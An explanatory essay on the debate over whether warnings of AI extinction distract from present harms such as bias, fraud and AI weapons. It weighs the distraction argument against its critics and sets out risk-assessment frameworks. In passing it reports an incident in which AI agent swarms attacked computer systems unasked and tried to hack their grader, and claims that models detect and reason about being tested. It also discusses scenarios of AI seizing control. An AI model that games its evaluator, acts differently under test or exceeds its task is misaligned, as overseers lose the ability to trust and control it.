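# Disputes over AI Existential Risk and the Assessment of Present and Catastrophic Harms

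## What does it mean to say that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms?

The dispute over existential risk and present harms from AI is about priorities. Some researchers, executives and politicians warn that AI systems more capable than people could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Critics reply that these warnings draw concern, money and regulation away from harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination by automated decisions, fraud, job loss and injury to vulnerable users. Versions of this argument, called the distraction hypothesis, go back at least to 2016. Some people hold the reverse view and treat the everyday harms as the distraction.

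The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Associated Press quoted his charge that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about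 pressure to cut corners later.

So Coxon's resignation is testimony about what people inside the companies believe, more than a report of any particular failure. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger quickly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

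Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves.

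Others thought the debate focused on the wrong problem. As early as 10 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, granted that Coxon could testify to the thinking inside the companies, but argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made those companies richer and more powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI used in war. The same day, Ball (2026) made the objection in his headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accused technology leaders of marketing their products as superintelligent "instead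 of discussing faulty, unreliable systems".

These replies treat several complaints as one. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three cynical explanations for why AI companies warn of extinction: to advertise how powerful their products are, to win favorable regulation, or to distract from other harms. On the distraction explanation, every inch of newspaper given to extinction is "one less inch that can be spent on plagiarism and water use". Alexander rejects all three, pointing out that researchers with no company ties are just as worried and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is good evidence about motive, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings draw attention away from other harms, because a sincere warning can crowd out other news as thoroughly as a cynical one. Whether a warning has this effect is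 also a separate question from whether it is correct.

### From the "blind spot" to the extinction statement

Most of this exchange had happened before. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, published a commentary in *Nature* titled "There is a blind spot in AI research". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites it as an example of the view that long-term concerns are overblown and distract from real problems. Crawford also wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 of "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

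Two public appeals in 2023 brought the dispute to a much larger audience. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a temporary moratorium. Its signatories warned of digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

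Critics responded fiercely, and Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected reactions from them in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Among them was Calo, who seven years after the blind-spot commentary was still urging people to spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these things are "actually happening". *Nature*'s editors made a similar argument in the editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", fearing that talk of extinction leads people to overlook immediate concerns.

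### Present, catastrophic and existential harm

Present harms are those that AI systems cause now or are about to cause. A standard example is biased software that helps decide who receives a public service.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that a single event or process does very large-scale damage, such as killing thousands of people or more, whether or not humanity survives. In his essay, Amodei describes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems earlier in 2026 without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could seize the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a catastrophe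 from which civilization would recover.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition puzzles people. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase he found grimly funny, since it is hard to think what would be similarly bad. The usual answer is a world in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Alexander cites, over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

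Sætra and Danaher show how all of these dangers can arise in public services. Discrimination in these services is nearly certain. If water and electricity networks come to rely on AI, operators could gradually lose control of them. This would take longer to happen and could be catastrophic. A runaway system might even destroy humanity through the water supply and the chemicals in it, though they consider this improbable.

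Every existential disaster is also a catastrophe, though few catastrophes are existential. "Present" describes a harm's timing and puts no limit on its size. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), a Jacobin interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, notes in its introduction that militaries increasingly use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight, and that the technology is already killing people. Those deaths are a present harm, and would still be one if they reached catastrophic numbers.

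### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Much of the older literature uses a different pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone went through the definitions that other writers had given and found that the labels shift their meaning, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 career guide, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

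- capabilities: how advanced the AI system has to be for the issue to arise;
- impacts: how soon society feels the consequences, and how far into the future they reach;
- certainty: how well people understand the issue, as against how much they must speculate;
- extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each is a sliding scale. They are related, since anyone who looks for the very largest harms will usually have to put up with more speculation, but a harm can sit high on one scale and low on the next. Four harms, placed roughly:

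| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in public services | Today's AI | Now, with possibly irreversible effects on inequality | High | Serious for those affected, far short of catastrophe |
| AI-directed weapons | Today's AI | Now | High: people have died | Lethal, with no clear ceiling |
| Botnet across the internet | Somewhat beyond the AI of September 2026 | Within 6–12 months, on Amodei's estimate | Moderate: extrapolated from a real incident | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
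| Human extinction | Superhuman AI | By 2030, in Coxon's warning | Disputed | Total |

Only discrimination comes close to the usual idea of a near-term issue, and even its consequences may be long-lasting. The botnet is long-term by almost every criterion except its date. The expected timing of extinction has changed the most since 2020, when Prunkl and Whittlestone could still describe "long-term" issues as tending to arise far into the future. The term no longer fits the fears of people who now expect superhuman AI within a few years.

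One practical problem with this confusion is that people misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it posed no existential threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at that time. The distinction matters now because a skeptic who relied on long timelines has to reckon with how fast AI has advanced, while one who doubted that early work could achieve anything may have been right then and wrong now. Amodei takes roughly the latter view of the 2023 pause letter. He thinks a pause made little sense when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act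 coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria.

These labels also lead people to neglect questions that fit neither one. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how today's data-intensive applications might change privacy norms over decades. That question concerns current technology and distant consequences, so neither camp has an obvious reason to study it.

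The scales also help to interpret the distraction hypothesis. Critics who set "real" harms against extinction mostly appeal to certainty. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which nobody has yet reached. People who put extinction first mostly appeal to extremity. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between certainty and extremity is perhaps a central cause of the divide. They add moral disagreements that no forecast would settle, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether the worst off should come first.

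### Two communities and a common method

The disagreement is also between two research communities. AI ethics grew up around fairness, accountability and social harm, and AI safety around the problem of controlling increasingly capable systems. Sætra and Danaher describe people in AI safety as largely comfortable with putting numbers on every risk, while people in AI ethics more often see the choice of which risks to count as itself political. They nevertheless call the split arbitrary and unnecessary. Plenty of work fits neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, placed their own research between the two, on the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term AI.

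A risk assessment should be able to handle the claims of both communities. Assessing a risk means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Sætra and Danaher take their approach from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body that defines risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence. For each risk, an assessor considers the magnitude of the event, its impact on the organization, the likelihood that it will reach a chosen benchmark, and the scope for controlling it better. The assessor can then plot risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. In an illustration they stress is tentative, Sætra and Danaher place discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact.

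Evidence for the estimates comes partly from evaluations, which are tests of an AI system's abilities, behavior or effects. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, so their good behavior in a test may not reliably predict their behavior elsewhere.

Benthall sets out a slightly different formula, common in the study of natural disasters:

R = H × E × V

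Here H is the probability of a hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For a flood, these would be the chance of high water, the value of the houses on the plain, and how badly water damages them. In the extinction case, E is every human life from then on, which is so large that the product depends mainly on H and V, the terms people have specified least. Benthall complains that "AI" is too vague to serve as a hazard. Marcus's main objection concerns V. He says he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. Both objections concern terms that somebody would have to estimate, and neither shows that the risk is zero.

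### Three claims under one word

"Distraction" can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction displaces concern about AI's present harms. It depends on crowding out, where one concern gains at another's expense. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, gave limited research funding and attention as the reason. But it is much less obvious that public worry is limited in the way that space in a newspaper is. People who hear that AI might kill them could become more suspicious of AI in general, including the software that screens their job applications. Economists would call that complementarity, where one concern raises another. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing what the public, funders or legislators do about present harms with and without warnings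 of extinction, and the answer may well differ between the three.

The reverse claim is that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic ones. Some writers in the "long-term" camp, including Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, have suggested that the problems they study dwarf any near-term concern. On that view, diverting even a modest amount of effort could do great harm. There is a psychological reason to take this claim seriously. Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* revives an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. No photograph can show the end of humanity the way it can show a ruined city. If Anders was right, familiar harms will tend to get more attention even when they are the smaller danger. Showing that this has happened would require cases in which work on present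 harms led someone to drop or delay a precaution against catastrophe.

The remaining claim is that the quarrel itself gets in the way of assessing risk. Sætra and Danaher warn that without proper discussion of AI risk, society could end up managing neither short-term nor long-term risks. This claim doesn't depend on a fixed supply of money or attention. Both communities could be well funded and still fail to produce a usable assessment if each spent its effort on the other's motives instead of estimating likelihoods. Conversely, an agency whose staff get along could still underfund one set of problems to pay for the other. Evidence for the claim would show that assessments go undone, or are done worse, because the people who should be making them are fighting.

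## Is the distraction argument sound?

People who make the distraction argument have good evidence that attention is limited and that AI companies can profit from a debate about the future. They have much less evidence that present harms would get more concern, money or regulation if the warnings of extinction stopped. So the general argument fails for now. A narrower version holds where the number of places is fixed, as on a summit's agenda or in a legislature's calendar, because extinction can take a place that fraud or bias would otherwise have had.

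Critics give two different arguments that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. Some say that people and institutions can deal with only so much at once, regardless of who gives the warning or why. Others say that AI companies gain when the public debates hypothetical machines instead of the faulty products already on sale. A reply to one argument often doesn't answer the other.

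### A limited supply of attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the attention version of the argument in full, in reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year," they wrote. Academics can study only some of the dangers facing humanity, and funders have to choose among them. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a dramatic danger can come to dominate public debate. They compare the risk from AI to that of a large asteroid impact, which is a known existential risk and has happened before. Yet governments spend little on preventing one, because it is improbable and other problems, such as the move to clean energy, are more pressing.

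Richards and colleagues draw a fairly modest conclusion. They want some research on existential risk to continue, believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere, and grant that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. But they object to making preventing extinction a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, because they think this would necessarily take attention and resources away from privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers.

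Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is even more sympathetic to the people giving the warnings. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, and added that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. His main example is jobs. He wants a policy that encourages employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and fears nobody will discuss one if the panic is all about AI killing everyone. Regli applies the same reasoning to risk assessors in *Assessing the Risks of AI*, warning that existential scenarios "can crowd out more realistic assessments" of likely harms.

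The weak point in the 2023 essay is its claim that "prioritizing existential risk may impair our ability to mitigate known risks" but that the converse is not true. Limited attention cannot by itself produce a one-way effect, because an hour that a regulator spends on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on runaway AI. The asymmetry has to come from the remedies. Richards and colleagues think that work on today's problems also protects against later ones, since people who have learned to resist AI-written scams would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. But rules designed for a superintelligence may do damage now. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also hamper efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. That is a real drawback, though only of that policy. A rule that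 keeps autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons wouldn't have this drawback, and Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree to that rule.

Much also depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however improbable God may be, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning even the remotest danger would outrank everything else. The objection works against someone who argues from a tiny probability, but not against Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%. The essay called extinction extremely unlikely and placed it in the distant future. If that is right, limited attention is a good reason to focus on other problems, but if Coxon's date of 2030 is right, it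 is a reason to drop other things and work on preventing extinction.

### What companies stand to gain

Timnit Gebru, who worked at Google before founding the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that the warnings serve AI companies' interests. Interviewed by Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings are a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest round to the share listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing and to the defense contracts they want. A month earlier, on Democracy Now!, she had also argued that executives who market their systems as superintelligent are lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws".

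Liability is the most concrete part of this case. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a vulnerable user, a victim can take the company to court. Nobody can sue over harm from a superintelligence that hasn't been built yet, so a company can warn about it at length without admitting fault in anything it sells.

Lennard sets aside the question of motive. "Regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe," she writes, the subject offers them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable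 discussing unproven threats than data centers, surveillance, hacking incidents or AI in warfare.

Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, traces the distraction tactic to a contradiction in how AI companies raise money. To attract capital, their leaders have to say that AI will transform everything, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right institutions to guide it. He argues that one way to avoid this problem is to issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, "diverting journalists and politicians from thinking about present-day governance" such as rules on facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.

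These writers give plausible accounts of why a company might like the subject, but none shows that the tactic worked. A more obvious explanation for the timing that Lennard finds suspicious is that the executives were responding to Coxon's resignation that same week. ABC News describes companies that saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders, which is opportunism more than a plan.

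The motive is also hard to test, because critics can fit it to opposite outcomes. In her November interview, Gebru said that the companies had been playing up the danger ahead of their share listings, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to list. Two weeks later, Anthropic went public in the largest initial offering on record, the Associated Press reported. A company's decision about whether to list can't be evidence of the motive if either choice would count as a sign of it.

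### Four supposed effects of extinction talk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that critics had mostly made the distraction argument in interviews, editorials and blog posts, and seldom in a form that a philosopher could check. They rebuilt it from those sources with explicit premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation; it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
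2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They judge the argument largely unsupported. People on both sides work for organizations with an interest in the dispute. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 essay against prioritizing extinction risk, is a vice president at Google.

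**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was more than three times that amount. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction brought the money in. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made investors more interested in generative AI, and the faster development that followed made other people more worried. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell over a few days in September 2026, when the warnings were unusually loud. A few days of trading are weak evidence about years of investment, but they don't suggest that talk of doom reliably sells shares. Even if it did, some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

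**Executives in policy discussions.** The rebuttal is now much weaker on this point. Swoboda and colleagues granted that executives were prominent but pointed out that academics, politicians and philanthropists had also signed the 2023 statement. By September 2026, executives were much closer to the center of these discussions. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September, and that six days later executives from these companies, SpaceX, Meta, Google and Nvidia joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

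It is less clear that extinction talk put the executives there. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives long dominated policy on their own products while playing the risks down, so wealth and power are enough to explain why executives have a say in policy. Fear of extinction does not explain why the White House standards are voluntary, either. According to ABC News, Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax and shown little interest in regulating AI. His administration would probably have preferred voluntary standards whatever the executives said. The standards may still distract from present harms if politicians treat them as a substitute for law, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can have this effect. They add that the breadth of the possible dangers strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

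Swoboda and colleagues offer two weak examples against the claim that companies steer debate toward future risks. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But Google couldn't ignore this embarrassment, and a company that responds when it has to may still change the subject whenever it can. In the second example, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this to mean that OpenAI preferred to suppress discussion of all harms. But a company can silence its staff and still choose which dangers its chief executive talks about.

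Shoker's list of neglected subjects is better evidence, but it partly supports the distraction argument and partly weakens it. She says that talk of existential risk means "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", and she mentions AI systems that already help to kill people in war. But hacking by AI agents, which is also on her list, is central to the warnings about existential risk. Amodei based his scenario of a hijacked internet on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. His essay may have drawn readers' attention away from data centers, but it probably also told many of them about a harm that had already happened.

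To counter the claim that warnings of extinction distract legislators from present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He argued, among other things, that the vetoed bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized models. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while other people are warning of extinction. They don't show that the warnings took no attention away from those harms, because legislators still had to spend time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Both examples are also out of date, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic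 AI risk later that year.

The reconstruction also makes the distraction argument too easy to refute. Its first premise asserts all four effects together, so refuting any one of them makes the argument unsound, even though someone defending it needs only one effect that really does distract. None of the four is the effect that Richards and colleagues and Mollick care about most, the loss of ordinary attention among researchers, officials and the public. Swoboda and colleagues address that worry only when they discuss the second premise, where they answer that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They then concede that the four effects could lead to some distraction, though not necessarily a significant amount. Most of the dispute is about how much distraction remains, which can't be measured with examples.

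### Where the extra attention comes from

If talk of extinction grows, the additional attention could come from present harms, as the distraction hypothesis requires. It could also come from subjects unrelated to AI, or people could pay more attention overall, as when a newspaper hires more reporters or a government opens a new office. Richards and colleagues expect talk of extinction to draw attention from other AI harms and also from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. They don't estimate how the losses would be divided, though the distraction argument depends on that division.

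For example, suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month, of which eight are about present harms from AI and two are about extinction. Then the number of extinction stories rises to five.

| What happens | Present harms | Extinction | Other subjects | Present harms as a share of AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% |
| Extinction displaces present harms | 5 | 5 | 90 | 50% |
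| Extinction displaces other subjects | 8 | 5 | 87 | 62% |
| The newspaper adds three stories | 8 | 5 | 90 | 62% |
| Interest in AI rises generally | 10 | 5 | 85 | 67% |

The share of AI stories about present harms falls in every case, but crowding out happens only in the first. In the last case, the newspaper runs more stories about present harms than before, yet a critic who looked only at the share would still see a distraction.

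Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a distraction. Suppose stories about present harms rose from eight to ten a month because of ChatGPT, but would have risen to twelve if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction would then have displaced two stories a month even though coverage grew. This is a problem for Swoboda and colleagues, who rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. Using search data and other sources, he found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. Swoboda and colleagues use the arrival of ChatGPT to explain why extinction talk and investment rose together without one causing the other. ChatGPT could just as well have raised interest in both ethics and extinction. If so, the data cannot show that either helped the other.

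There are still good reasons to expect worries about AI to reinforce each other, at least among the public. Suspicion of AI can spread from one use to another, and in survey experiments warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that existential risk is a broad enough topic to draw attention to many other dangers, since anyone who asks how AI could cause a disaster soon has to consider weapons, manipulation and careless use. Richards and colleagues admit that talk of existential risk brings policymakers to AI safety, which also fits this view.

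Concerns about existential risk and present harms can grow together and still compete for people's time. A politician may become more anxious about both extinction and fraud, but a committee has limited time for hearings. Remedies may compete too. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which is a priority on some views of present harm but might be ineffective on some views of existential risk. An engineer with limited time would have to choose between that work and work aimed at existential risk.

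Real crowding out is therefore most likely in institutions with few places to give. The British government's 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is normal for an international meeting on a global problem, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. They reasonably defend the agenda, but they accept that present harms got less of it. Mulgan criticizes the institute that Britain launched at the summit, which tests foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. He thinks this work is important but covers only a tiny fraction of the risks. He says initiatives of this kind absorb talented people who might otherwise be writing enforceable rules. This is a good hypothesis, but it depends on what those people would have done without the summit. Some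 might have worked on facial recognition, and others might have taken jobs at AI companies.

### Sincere warnings can still serve a company

Alexander answers the interest version by looking at who gives the warnings and when the warnings began. Many of the most worried people had nothing to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If money explained who gives warnings, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

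The history of the warnings also counts against the cynics. Alexander quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee at OpenAI, worried about how to make rival AI organizations cooperate on safety. That same year he hired an adviser who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly kept returning to how the company could raise more money. The idea behind Amodei's 2026 call for companies to slow down together dates back to at least 2017, so he did not invent it for the share listing. Gebru's own recollections also support Alexander. She remembers asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he told her that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

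Alexander also says that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". That is plausible because, as Swoboda and colleagues explain, a company that frightens people about future AI will probably make voters and officials more suspicious of the AI it already sells, and so lead to more regulation. Some people in the industry seem to agree, because they have promoted the opposite message. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found industry insiders and political groups trying to keep AI unregulated by amplifying claims that the warnings are a ploy. Even Marcus, who thinks Coxon's forecast is wrong, objected to the lies people were spreading about him.

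The reply succeeds against the charge that executives invented the danger, but sincerity proves less than Alexander suggests, partly because a sincere belief can be false. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders mean what they say but adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He suspects that their belief reflects a shared culture, since in his view almost the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement devoted to improving human reasoning. A shared culture might explain agreement inside the companies, but it is a less convincing explanation for the views of the researchers in the survey Alexander cites, who were mostly academics with no company affiliation.

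A company can profit from a warning that its leaders truly believe. Its employees have many sincere worries, and the company decides which worries to put into essays and speeches. Amodei's record since 2013 shows that he did not make up his fear, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have publicized a fear that was bad for business as energetically. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the remedies in Amodei's essay "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of good faith than an essay, though it doesn't help people whom existing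 products have harmed.

Lobbying records could distinguish between the two possibilities. Mulgan accuses technology leaders of supporting regulation in public while working against it in private, and cites an estimate that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the United States in the first half of 2026. That total doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. The interest version gains real support if a company that warns of extinction also pays lobbyists to weaken bills on liability, surveillance or hiring software, even if the company's chief executive is sincere. If the lobbyists instead ask for stricter rules on both extinction risk and present harms, the interest version becomes much weaker.

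## Could a focus on present harms be the distraction?

A focus on present harms would be the distraction if superintelligence were likely to kill everyone and if work on bias or fraud kept people from preventing that. The evidence for both conditions is disputed or thin. But people who put catastrophe first are at least right that the certainty of other harms is no reason to dismiss a possible disaster on this scale.

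Some campaigners against extinction from AI complain that people with lesser worries have already taken over their movement. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* recounts how the campaigners first called their cause "AI safety", until "other factions with concerns smaller than human extinction" adopted the name. They switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest campaigners, eventually coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism". If this history is right, a government could spend heavily on "AI safety" without making extinction less likely.

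Others who fear catastrophe deny that present and catastrophic harms compete for attention. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, see a "false appearance of scarcity" and argue that work on safe machines would also help with the problems skeptics put first. This is a reply to the distraction hypothesis, but it applies equally to the reverse claim, because if there is enough attention for both, present harms can't crowd out catastrophic ones either.

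Cases of such crowding out are hard to find. The best candidate is Governor Newsom's veto in California, which he justified partly by the danger from smaller models. But he had other reasons and later signed a different law, so concern about other harms at most delayed and altered the precaution.

### Why a small chance can be enough

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) wants people to work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. He doesn't call present harms a distraction, but he criticizes the 2023 *Nature* editorial for dismissing catastrophic risks. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

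The rule follows from there being two ways to be wrong, one usually worse than the other. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares a hospital with a court. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack victims, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. With extinction, the worse mistake is to ignore a real danger, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside.

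Price mentions the ignored iceberg warnings on the *Titanic*, but he describes the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster in detail. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the O-rings, elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the January 1986 launch, he warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to drop below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died.

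NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Boisjoly would have been right to demand a delay even at those odds, although a shuttle would usually have returned safely.

For AI, the possible loss is eight billion people. Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Many AI researchers, including over half of those in the survey Alexander cites, put the actual risk far higher. So a critic who wants to drop the subject has to show that the chance is negligible and allow for being mistaken.

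That last requirement is very demanding. Suppose a critic is 99% sure of an argument that the danger is zero, and the chance of extinction would be 10% if the argument failed. The critic must still accept an overall chance of 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Price's limit.

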